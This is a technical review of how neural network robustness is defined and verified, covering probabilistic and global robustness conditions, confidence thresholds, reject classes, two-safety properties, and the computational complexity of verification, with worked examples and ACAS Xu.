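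Under this definition, when two random inputs lie within distance r of each other, the network's outputs should almost always differ by at most k times as much as the inputs do. The factor k is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function can stretch distances. The definition assumes a known input distribution and no adversary. To check whether a network meets the definition, the proposed algorithm puts two copies of the network side by side, uses over-approximation to enclose every pair of inputs that might violate the bound, and then samples inside that enclosure to estimate the probability of a real violation. The paper reports no experiments.

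Requiring the two inputs to be close is a problem for images. None of the roughly 50 million pairs of MNIST test images are within 0.1 of each other, so probabilistic robustness at that radius concerns an event that almost never occurs in the data. It also leaves out most adversarial examples, because the input distribution is unlikely to produce a digit with carefully computed noise added to it.

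A follow-up by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, gets its input distribution from a generative model, a second network that turns 100 random numbers into an image. The method takes a small box of these random numbers, over-approximates the images that the generator can produce from it, and computes an upper limit on the classifier's Lipschitz constant over those images. It also computes the exact probability of the box. In principle, boxes with low enough limits and enough total probability would together prove probabilistic robustness.

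On MNIST, boxes that extended 0.00001 in each direction gave limits between 10.7 and 17.5, depending on their position. At 0.001, the limit was 115.4 for every position tested, and it was still 115.4 at 0.1. By then, the over-approximation included every possible image, so this was the limit for the entire domain. Each of the 100 random numbers follows a normal distribution and lands in an interval of width 0.2 at most 8% of the time, so even the largest of these boxes has a probability of at most 10^−110. The volume problem therefore recurs in this space, because covering it with small boxes would take an astronomical number of them, and larger boxes give only the global limit. The paper leaves open how to choose the boxes.

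*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a given input distribution. Its method divides the input space into regions, looks for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. Samples only help to find these regions, so the range has no sampling error. The range applies to the distribution that the user supplied, which may differ from the distribution of inputs the network receives in use.

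### Averages inside the ball

Mu and Lim also make the perturbation random. Their measure, tower robustness, is the probability that the network answers correctly on a random point in the ball around a labelled input drawn from the data. They assume that the test set is a fair sample and that the label stays the same throughout the ball.

For each test image, they draw random neighbours and apply an exact statistical test of whether the network misclassifies at most a share κ of the ball, allowing a probability α of a wrong conclusion. If a share q of the images pass, their lower bound on tower robustness is

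(1 − κ)·(q − α)/(1 + α).

With the default κ = α = 0.1, an image passes if the network classifies 22 random neighbours correctly, since 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. The lower bound at these settings is at most 73.6%, even if every image passes, but stricter settings allow higher bounds. A sign error in the derivation makes the bound looser than necessary but still valid.

Mu and Lim tested six training methods on the 10,000 test images of each dataset, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a method designed to perform well on most perturbations of an input had the best lower bound, just over 90.6%. Adversarial training, which trains on the strongest perturbations an attack can find, came second at slightly over 80%. These figures treat the observed q as the true share, so they don't account for the sampling error of about 1.4 points.

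A network trained to make worst-case proofs possible had one of the lowest bounds on tower robustness. This is less surprising given that tower robustness is ordinary accuracy on slightly noisy inputs, as Mu and Lim show. A network could score 99.9% and still have an adversarial example in every ball, if those examples fill only a tiny part of each ball. Tower robustness is therefore a much better guide to how a network handles sensor noise than to how it handles an attacker.

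Li and colleagues keep more of the local condition. They count an input as robust if violations make up at most a chosen share of its ball, then estimate how many inputs from a model of realistic data are robust in this sense. When violations are very rare, random points from the ball will probably miss them all. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the share from the average and spread of the network's margins, which follow a roughly normal distribution in small balls, and correct the estimates with a slower method for sampling rare events. Setting the tolerated share to zero would restore the worst-case condition, but no finite sample can establish that a share is exactly zero.

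### Marginal guarantees

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) let an adversary choose any point in the ball and average only over everything else. They begin with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a robust radius from the votes. This takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image. Their proxy certificate replaces most of those runs with a single run on one noisy copy, and approves the input if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold.

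The proxy can falsely approve an input, meaning that it approves the input even though a perturbation has changed the prediction. On average, this is guaranteed to happen for at most 5% of inputs. The guarantee is marginal, which means the average is taken over random clean inputs, the data used to set the threshold, and the added noise. For each clean input, the attacker may choose any perturbation with ℓ2 norm at most r, but doesn't know the noise in advance.

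To set the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the slow certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images that the network has not trained on. They look for the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves an image that the slow certificate rejects. The rate of these errors must be below 5%, because the threshold must also remain valid under perturbation. At their usual noise level, the formula allows 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calculation adds one failure as a precaution, so with 500 images the rate cannot fall below 1/501, or about 0.2%. No threshold can meet the limit for r = 0.75, which is presumably why their main ImageNet results have no entry for the proxy at that radius. A variant that runs the network on 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image does reach that radius.

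On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, randomized smoothing with r = 0.14 certified 70.1% of images. The proxy alone approved 56.1%, with a false approval rate of 2.3%. It needed 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those only determined the label. Using randomized smoothing on every image that the proxy rejected raised the approved share to 72.4% and the number of runs per image to 829. That share is 2.3 points higher than with randomized smoothing alone, which matches the false approval rate.

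The 5% limit applies to all inputs, but a user who sees an approval wants to know how often approvals are wrong. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs and 5% of all inputs are false approvals, then about 9% of approvals are false. The difference can be much larger. In an experiment on classifying news texts, where the attacker could insert up to five words or word fragments, the proxy approved 4.5% of texts and the measured risk was 3.3%. The guarantee still held, even though up to three quarters of those approvals may have been unsound.

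The method assumes that the clean inputs in use come from the same distribution as the calibration images, or more precisely that their order carries no information. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the guarantee is sensitive to distribution shift and suggest recalibrating on a few recent inputs. They also assume that the attacker doesn't control which clean inputs arrive. The error rate can exceed the 5% limit for individual classes or for a single calibration. With a vision transformer at r = 0, the measured rate was 5.8%. The researchers recommend the proxy for uses where a bounded error rate is acceptable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the computationally intensive certificate.

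### Training the same network again

All these statistics describe one fixed network. Training the same design again produces a different network, and its certified share may be very different. The ten MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but at ε = 0.007 the standard deviation of their certified shares was 28.9 points. The gap between the best and the worst network reached 83 points.

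The choice of radius partly explains the differences between networks. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the average certified share falls by about 30 percentage points for each 0.001 increase in ε. A difference of 0.001 in how far two networks typically stay robust could therefore produce a 30-point gap on its own. So the networks may be more alike than they appear from the percentages. But some would still meet a requirement that sets a fixed radius and a minimum share, and others would fail it.

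More seeds would not remove the differences between networks on MNIST. With 100 images per network, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, far below the observed 28.9. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves and found that networks that scored high on one half scored high on the other, with a correlation of at least 96.6% at every radius.

The correlation between halves was weaker on Le and Cao's second dataset, images of the surface of Mars labelled for frost, falling as low as 31.1%. They conclude that certified robustness may not carry over well to unseen data, but the small sample could be the cause instead. At five of the six radii, the standard deviation between networks was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to what chance could produce even if all ten were equally robust. If the networks were about equally robust, their results on the two halves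 would show little correlation.

Developers who train ten networks and deploy the one with the best score also need a wider margin of error. With 100 seeds, the margin that holds for all ten networks at once is 17.3 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for a single network. Checking the chosen network on 100 fresh seeds brings the margin back to 13.6.

Le and Cao looked at 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness. Each paper's largest gain was between 2 and 10 points, and none reported confidence intervals. These gains are all smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset, although for the Mars networks the difference between that standard deviation and the largest gain is not statistically significant. Le and Cao trained their own networks in the ordinary way, so it is unclear whether networks trained for certification vary as much.

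## What would a guarantee for every input have to say?

A guarantee for every input can't rely on labels, because almost no input in the domain has one. It can still require consistency, by comparing the network's answers on inputs that lie close together. The obvious way to do this is to apply the formula for local robustness at every point of the domain instead of at one seed:

for every x and y in the domain with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε: class(x) = class(y).

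No useful classifier meets this condition.

### Why the obvious definition fails

An MNIST image of a 7 can be faded into an image of a 1 in ten equal steps. No pixel changes by more than 1 in total, so each image in the sequence is within 0.1 of the next. If the condition holds at ε = 0.1, each image has the same class as the next, so the 7 and the 1 have the same class. The same argument works for any two images, so a network that meets the condition must give every image in the domain the same class.

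A smaller ε only makes the sequence longer. The proof works for any network, and for any domain where small steps can lead from any input to any other. Every connected domain, meaning one that doesn't fall into separate pieces, has this property. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, reach the same result by looking at the point between two inputs where the class switches.

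The proof also gives a fast way to find a violation. The search starts with two inputs that the network classifies differently, tests their midpoint, and keeps a half whose ends have different classes. After 20 halvings, the network still assigns different classes to two inputs that differ by less than a millionth in every pixel.

Stored images have only 256 brightness levels, so their domain is a grid. The argument still works for any ε of at least 1/255, which is one brightness step. For any smaller ε, each ball contains only its own centre, so the condition holds trivially.

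A classifier can meet the condition without being constant if the domain splits into pieces more than ε apart. Some fairness verifiers use this fact. They divide the inputs by a categorical feature and compare only inputs within the same group. However, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that the class can then change only when a categorical feature changes. Images have only pixels and no categorical features, so an image classifier would again have to be constant.

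### Weaker conditions that a useful network can meet

Researchers have weakened the obvious definition in several ways. The weaker definitions differ mainly in what they allow near a decision boundary, where the two highest scores tie. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists some of them and concludes that the field still needs a precise definition.

An early repair compares scores instead of classes. It appears in *Reluplex* (2017), the paper on an early verifier of that name, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) develop it in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Writing fᵢ for the score of class i, it requires

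for every x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε: |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| ≤ δ for every i.

The toy network from the first section meets this condition. Its output never changes by more than twice the largest change in an input, so ε = 0.1 gives δ = 0.2. (Some papers swap ε and δ.) Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, write that no network can satisfy the *Reluplex* definition, because of the inputs near the boundary. Their claim is true of the condition on classes, but not of the condition the toy network meets.

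The (ε, δ) condition has the opposite weakness for classifiers, since a tiny change in scores can still change the class. But the class stays fixed within distance ε of any input whose top score leads by more than 2δ, because the top score falls by at most δ and any other score rises by at most δ. In the toy network, which labels outputs below 1.3 as "low", every input with an output below 1.1 stays "low" throughout its ball of radius 0.1. The seed (0.5, 0.25) has output 1.0, so the condition on the whole square implies the earlier result about that seed. *gRoMA* (2023) relaxes the condition and scores a network by the probability that a random pair of nearby inputs meets the bound.

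A bound on the Lipschitz constant covers all distances at once:

for every x and y in the domain: ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K·‖x − y‖.

It implies the previous condition with δ = Kε for every ε. Unlike the previous condition, it also forbids a sudden jump of up to δ between two almost identical inputs. Many network architectures satisfy it for some K, so the important question is how small K is, as Boetius and Leue (2023) note in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. For the toy network, K is 2.

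Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, go back to comparing classes, but let the network decline to answer. They add a reject class, ⊥, and require

for every x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε: F(x) = ⊥, or F(y) = ⊥, or F(x) = F(y),

where F is the network's answer. Regions of different classes may no longer touch. A strip of rejected inputs at least ε wide has to separate them.

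Rejecting every input within ε/2 of a boundary is enough to meet the definition. If two accepted inputs of different classes were at most ε apart, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both and would need both classes. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that this works for any trained classifier, by keeping its answers where they are provably stable and rejecting all other inputs. On the toy network at ε = 0.1, it's enough to reject inputs whose outputs fall between 1.2 and 1.4, which make up 13.5% of the square. But a network that rejects everything also meets the definition, so the guarantee is informative only alongside the share of real inputs that the network accepts and classifies correctly. Leino and colleagues hope that training will confine the rejections to inputs unlike real data.

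The last two repairs use the network's confidence. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of them:

conf(x) = e^(top score) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes).

Where two top scores tie, the confidence is at most 1/2. Athavale and colleagues' 2024 definition, now called the asymmetric version, applies only near confident inputs:

for every x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε: if conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(y).

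Two nearby inputs may have different classes if the network has low confidence in both, but if it has high confidence in one, every input within ε must have the same class, even at low confidence. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2024) uses the same idea, with the margin as the measure of confidence. The two measures are equivalent when there are two classes, but with ten, a margin of ln 3 can mean a confidence anywhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the other eight scores. The paper also covers other perturbations, such as changing the brightness of an image or shifting it sideways.

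In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a symmetric version, which requires both inputs to be confident:

for every x and y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε: if conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ, then class(x) = class(y).

Their example is a photo of a dog that the network classifies correctly with 95% confidence. After a few pixels change, the network classifies it as a cat with 60% confidence. The asymmetric version forbids this, but the symmetric version allows it at a threshold of 80%, because a careful system would reject the second answer or pass it to a person. The symmetric version is the reject-class definition with a specific rule, which is to reject any answer with a confidence of at most τ.

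| Condition | Allows between neighbours | Forbids between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded output change | a class change, if no score moves by more than δ | a larger move in any score, even if the class stays the same |
| Lipschitz bound | a class change, if the scores move gradually | any sudden jump in the scores |
| Reject class | any change in scores, including a change from a class to ⊥ | two different classes, however unsure the network is |
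| Asymmetric confidence | different classes, if both inputs are unsure | any other class next to a confident input |
| Symmetric confidence | different classes, if at least one input is unsure | different classes, if both inputs are confident |

Sun and colleagues instead look for adversarial examples in small isolated patches of a class and in thin protrusions from a larger region, with size limits for both. Ordinary boundaries between classes therefore don't count as failures. But a large region with the wrong class would pass, and the result depends on the chosen limits.

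### The two confidence versions on one classifier

Athavale and colleagues compare their two versions on a classifier with a single input x and the scores (x, 0). It outputs class A when x is at least 0, and class B otherwise. Its confidence in A is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which exceeds 0.75 when x is above ln 3, or about 1.10. By symmetry, its confidence in B exceeds 0.75 when x is below −ln 3. These two regions are therefore 2·ln 3 ≈ 2.20 apart.

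At ε = 1.5, no two neighbours lie in different confident regions, so the symmetric version holds. The asymmetric version fails because the input 1.1 belongs to A with a confidence just above 75%, while −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, belongs to B with a confidence of 60%.

On this classifier, the asymmetric version holds up to a radius of ln 3 and the symmetric version up to twice that. More generally, on any box-shaped domain, the asymmetric version at ε implies the symmetric version at 2ε, by the same midpoint argument as for the reject class. The reverse doesn't hold, because a boundary can be very close to one confident region and far from the other.

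The pair 1.1 and −0.4 also shows a risk that the dog example leaves out. Suppose the original input is −0.4, and the system refers every answer with a confidence of 75% or less to a person. It would refer this one, but an attacker who adds 1.5 to the input turns it into 1.1, which the system accepts as A. The symmetric version permits this attack, so the original behind a confident answer may have been an unsure input of another class. The asymmetric version forbids it, so a confident answer means that the original input had the same class, provided nobody moved it by more than ε.

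### Properties that need two runs

With a seed, the required class is already known, so a single run of the network can expose a violation. Boetius and Leue explain that without a seed, a counterexample to any of these conditions has to be a pair of inputs. Properties that can only be shown to fail by comparing two runs are called two-safety properties. They are a type of hyperproperty, which relates several runs of the same program. Computer security has long used hyperproperties, for example to check that secret data doesn't influence what a program reveals.

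Monotonicity is another two-safety property. A bank might require that more debt never raises an applicant's credit score. For two inputs x and y that agree everywhere except that yᵢ ≥ xᵢ, the condition is fⱼ(y) ≤ fⱼ(x). (Boetius and Leue's printed formula leaves out the requirement that the other inputs agree. Taken literally, it would force the score to ignore everything except debt.)

Dependency fairness requires a network to assign the same class to inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. If the attribute has five possible values, Boetius and Leue compare five runs of the network at once. The fading argument doesn't rule this property out, because changing the attribute only produces other versions of the same person. Boetius and Leue consider the property too simple a standard, since any network that never receives the attribute satisfies it, and withholding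 the attribute isn't enough to make real decisions fair.

Athavale and colleagues (2024) also let the other attributes differ by up to ε. A sequence of small steps can then lead from any applicant to any other, so an exact requirement would again force the classifier to be constant. They therefore apply their confidence threshold to fairness as well.

### Turning a comparison into an ordinary query

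Boetius and Leue convert hyperproperties into ordinary queries about a single output by building a larger network. A small auxiliary network first turns a box of numbers into the inputs to compare. Each input then goes through its own copy of the original network. A second auxiliary network combines the results into a single number, which is zero or positive exactly when the condition holds for those inputs.

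For bounded output change, the box contains an input x and a list of shifts t, each between −ε and ε. The first auxiliary network outputs x and y = clip(x + t), where clipping moves any value outside the domain back to its edge. This produces every pair of inputs within ε of each other and no other pairs. The second auxiliary network computes

δ − maxᵢ |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)|.

The designer sets the auxiliary networks' weights by hand, without training, using exact identities such as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and |a| = max(a, −a). The verifier therefore handles only operations that occur in normal networks.

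On the toy network with ε = 0.1, the box has four dimensions: x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two shifts between −0.1 and 0.1. At x = (0.5, 0) with shifts (0.1, 0), the two copies return 1.0 and 1.2. For δ = 0.2, the final number at this point is 0, which is its minimum over the box, so the property holds. For δ = 0.15, the same point gives −0.05 and is a counterexample.

The reject-class definition combines score comparisons with "and" and "or", which become minimum and maximum. A Lipschitz bound depends on the inputs as well as the outputs, so the second auxiliary network receives both. Confidence thresholds are harder to encode because softmax isn't piecewise linear. With two classes, verifiers can avoid softmax because conf(x) > τ is equivalent to a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). With more classes, they have to approximate softmax.

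The conversion is exact, so the large network passes if and only if the original has the property. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a promising tool for such queries but report no experiments. The conversion does not make the property easier to verify. An MNIST query must cover the entire domain, with 1,568 numbers instead of 784 and twice as many ReLUs. *Reluplex* could prove its global condition only on small networks.

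### A 2023 critique of robustness checking

Izza and Marques-Silva draw far broader conclusions from the impossibility result. They treat every point in the domain as a possible input because verifiers based on logical reasoning do. They also assume that the classifier isn't constant, and that either its features are real-valued or ε is at least one step of a discrete feature. The obvious global condition then fails at every such ε. If the features are real-valued, there is also a point where local robustness fails at every radius.

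One example is a classifier that takes a single number as input and switches class at about 0.6946. A check at the training point 0.7 correctly proves the classifier robust there for radii up to about 0.0054, but at the switching point it is not robust for any positive radius.

They then take a published definition of certified robustness, which requires that, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within some set around it. "Any input" includes points on the decision boundary, so they conclude that nobody can certify robustness. But the argument only rules out one fixed radius for all inputs. If the radius may differ, every input with a clear top score has some positive radius, because the scores change continuously, and only exact ties have none.

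Izza and Marques-Silva argue that the annual verification competition samples points that miss the failures, so any results showing robustness are "necessarily incorrect". This doesn't follow, because a proof about the ball around one seed remains true whatever the network does at a boundary elsewhere. Their objection does apply to calling a whole network robust because a set of seeds passed.

They also searched for violating pairs in 13 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks were binarized, which makes them simpler and easier to analyse. The search found a violating pair in every network, even when only a single input value could change. Most searches took less than ten seconds, and the slowest took 158 seconds. Since such pairs must exist, the experiment shows only that they are easy to find, not that they look like digits or photographs.

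A confidence threshold answers the critique because not every change of class then counts as a failure. The proof relies on points at the boundary, where the confidence is at most 1/2, so a threshold of 1/2 or more excludes them. A network still fails the condition if its confidence rises too steeply next to a boundary. A reject class works in a similar way. Izza and Marques-Silva describe using one as moving from checking a finished classifier to training a robust one, but the construction in *Beyond Robustness* needs no retraining.

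Another reply is to restrict the domain, and Izza and Marques-Silva discuss two ways to do this. One is to use an input distribution, but it has to be estimated from a tiny fraction of the domain, and it makes strange inputs unlikely without making them impossible. The other, which they leave to future work, is to exclude impossible combinations of features with explicit rules.

Such rules would make the obvious condition workable only if they split the domain into pieces more than ε apart. That seems unlikely for handwriting, because a person could write a series of plausible digits that change gradually from a 1 into a 7. Li and colleagues distinguish the network's boundary from the true one, where the correct label changes. Even a perfect classifier has to switch class at the true boundary, so a guarantee over a restricted domain would probably still need a threshold or a reject class.

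Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen keep the whole domain because a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally doesn't exist. If their condition holds for all confident inputs, it holds for the meaningful ones too. A counterexample, however, may be meaningless noise, so the network may still be robust on every real image.

### If the network is confidently wrong

Like local robustness, these conditions don't depend on the correct label. A network that classifies every image as a 7 with 99% confidence meets all five in the table. When a network is confidently wrong about an input, the asymmetric version guarantees that small changes to that input won't correct the error.

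If a network meets the asymmetric version at some ε and τ, and 90% of its labelled test inputs are both correctly classified and above the threshold, then its certified robust accuracy at ε is at least 90%, with no queries about individual seeds. Checking whether the guarantee covers a new input takes only one run of the network and a comparison of its confidence with τ. Under the symmetric version, a change within ε cannot make the network confidently misclassify those test inputs, but it may still make the network misclassify them with low confidence.

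Both versions also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the one-input classifier's scores by ten changes none of its decisions, but it brings the confident regions to within 0.22 of each other, and the symmetric version then fails at ε = 1.5. A developer could therefore pass the test by scaling the scores down, which moves the confident regions apart or eliminates them. For example, if the domain is the interval from −1 to 1, even the original classifier never exceeds 73% confidence, so at τ = 0.75 both versions hold at every radius because they apply to no input.

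Athavale and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that a network with low confidence can be safe in this empty sense. They argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and they treat the mismatch as a separate problem, miscalibration. In their 2026 work, Athavale and colleagues looked for at least one input above the threshold and found one for every benchmark except ACAS Xu. One such input shows that a guarantee isn't completely empty, but the share of test inputs above the threshold would be more informative because it shows how often the guarantee applies in practice.

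A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, while maximum calibration error is the largest gap. Both need labelled examples, so they describe the network only on inputs like those examples. The global guarantee also covers noise and unfamiliar objects, where a confident answer may be stable but still wrong.

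## How does the cost of covering a whole input domain grow?

The computation needed to prove a property for every input in a domain depends heavily on how the verifier divides the work. Both of the obvious ways to divide it can produce a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any method avoids exponential growth on every network. But many proofs are far shorter than the worst case, and verifiers can already cover the whole domain for some networks with a handful of input variables.

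### Boxes and linear regions

The simplest strategy is to tile the domain with small boxes and check each one as if it were the ball around a seed. If each of the d inputs spans a range of length 1, this takes 5^d cubes of side 0.2, the width of a ball with radius 0.1.

Another strategy follows the structure of the network. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. These boundaries cut the domain into linear regions. Within a region of a network with one hidden layer, every ReLU stays in one mode and the network is affine, so the verifier can settle the property there exactly. In d dimensions, n flat cuts create at most

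C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For 100 ReLUs and two inputs, this gives 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051.

| Inputs | Cubes of side 0.2 | Most linear regions with 100 ReLUs in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 79 million |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 784 | 10^548 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The last entry in the right-hand column is 2^100, the number of ways to set 100 ReLUs to on or off. The number of regions can't exceed this, however many inputs the network has, so with 42 or more inputs there are more cubes than regions. With fewer inputs there may be fewer cubes than regions, but one cube can overlap many regions. Its bounds may then be too loose, in which case the verifier has to cut it again.

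Both numbers measure the work that one strategy takes without shortcuts, and a proof can be shorter than either. For example, if a network outputs the average brightness of an MNIST image, a single interval calculation proves that the output never exceeds 1 anywhere in the domain, which covers all 10^548 cubes at once. On the toy network from the first section, one split along the diagonal proved the bound of 2.2 over the whole square, while the tiling has 25 squares. The number of pieces that branch and bound needs therefore depends on the network and the property as well as the size of the domain.

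### What complexity theory rules out

The *Reluplex* paper proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to problems in NP are easy to check, and here running the network once confirms a counterexample. "Complete" means that an efficient method for deciding whether a counterexample exists would also solve every other problem in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

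A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It translates a classic NP-complete problem, satisfiability, into a network. The problem starts from a list of m clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's three terms, with "not C" counting as 1 minus the input for C, then four ReLUs compute

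(2/3)·[ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, a clause contributes 1/3 to the output if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. With two true terms, for example, it contributes 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum output, because rounding them to the nearer end never lowers the total. Summed over all m clauses, the output can therefore reach m/3 exactly when some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies every clause. Proving that the output stays below m/3 over the whole domain also proves that no such choice exists.

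The 2026 verification competition included SAT ReLU, a benchmark built on the same idea. Ladner and colleagues describe it as 100 networks that encode random satisfiability problems with up to 100 variables, where every input may take any value from 0 to 1. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 queries with a limit of about 100 seconds per query. Tiling a domain with 100 inputs would take about 8 × 10^69 cubes, so the number of cubes can be a poor guide to how hard the proof is. The result is consistent with the theory, since specialised solvers also handle satisfiability problems of this size easily.

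NP-completeness leaves open whether verification becomes easy when a network has few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) largely settles this question. Let d be the number of inputs, n the number of neurons in the widest hidden layer, and ℓ the number of layers including the output layer, so ℓ − 1 are hidden. Each hidden layer can subdivide the linear regions formed by the layers before it, so their number grows at most in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d). Going through them one by one takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description.

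Froese and colleagues prove that this brute-force method is essentially optimal for deciding whether the output is positive for at least one input. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that satisfiability with k variables takes time exponential in k. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n must then grow in proportion to d in the worst case. With one hidden layer, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the brute-force running time by 2^5 = 32 for five inputs and by 2^10 = 1,024 for ten. The hypothesis rules out an algorithm that takes, say, 2^d·n³ steps, for which doubling the neurons would multiply the running time by eight regardless of the number of inputs.

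Depth can also make the problem hard, even when a few cubes cover the whole domain. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if they may have many layers. Five "cubes" of side 0.2 cover the domain of such a network, but each layer can fold the line of possible inputs again and double the number of linear pieces.

### Two ways around the hardness that don't work

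Restricting the network makes only some properties easier to verify. Input-convex networks allow only non-negative weights after the first layer, which makes the output a convex, bowl-shaped function of the input. The minimum of such a function is easy to find, so a verifier can efficiently prove that the output stays above some value. But *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that computing the Lipschitz constant of such a network is still hard.

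Their proof uses networks that add up ReLU(aᵢ·x) over the hidden neurons, where aᵢ is neuron i's list of weights. At any point, the slope of the output is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. The Lipschitz constant for straight-line distance is therefore the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the aᵢ. The toy network has this form, with weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each has length √2, and their sum (2, 0) has length 2, so the constant is 2. With n neurons, there are 2^n subsets of weight vectors to consider. Geometric arguments reduce this to roughly n^(d−1) for d inputs, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that an exact method probably can't do much better.

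If an approximate answer is acceptable, then for any fixed relative error there are algorithms for which the exponent of n in the running time doesn't depend on d, the number of inputs. But the new result shows that, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, no algorithm's running time can grow only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, with a power that doesn't depend on d.

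In *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) prove the exact hardness result for a family of distances that includes straight-line distance. They also mention that an AI system independently proved the straight-line case. The family does not include the ℓ∞ norm, which most seed queries use. For convex networks under that norm, there is an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of n that does not depend on d.

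The difficulty of verifying neural networks does not seem to depend on weights that line up exactly. In this respect verification differs from the simplex method for linear programs, which is extremely slow on some carefully designed problems but fast once their numbers are changed slightly at random. Soltanalian studies the same kind of change in networks whose original weights and constants lie between −1 and 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to each value. Even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on average for every such network, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

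The proof starts from lists of m clauses where either some choice satisfies every clause or every choice fails at least a tenth of them. The network's largest possible output is m/3 in the first case and at most m/3 − m/30 in the second. With the threshold halfway between these two values, the noise changes the verdict with a probability of at most e^(−m/8).

### What hardness doesn't imply

All these theorems concern the worst-case network of a given size. Soltanalian states that the result does not address whether typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the same is true of the other theorems. Training might produce networks that are much easier to verify than the worst case, and the competition results suggest that it often does.

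The theorems also set no particular limit on the size of network that can be verified. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) wrongly infers from NP-completeness that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. α,β-CROWN has proved local properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters.

In the worst case, a query about a single seed is as hard as a query about the whole domain. The set of all inputs between 0 and 1 is itself an ℓ∞ ball, with radius 0.5 and its centre at mid-grey, and scaling up the first layer's weights can fit the same hard problem into a ball of any radius. Small balls are easier in practice because they leave most ReLUs stable in trained networks, but this need not hold for every network.

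### ACAS Xu: five inputs

The best-studied networks with few inputs belong to ACAS Xu, the system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn. Its original design looks up each advisory in a table. According to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), the table takes up two gigabytes, and 45 neural networks compress it to 2.4 megabytes. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same height.

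Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. It gives a score to each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from the company behind the MATLAB software, lists the ranges of the five inputs:

| Input | Range |
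|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | −180° to 180° |
| Heading of the other aircraft | −180° to 180° |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

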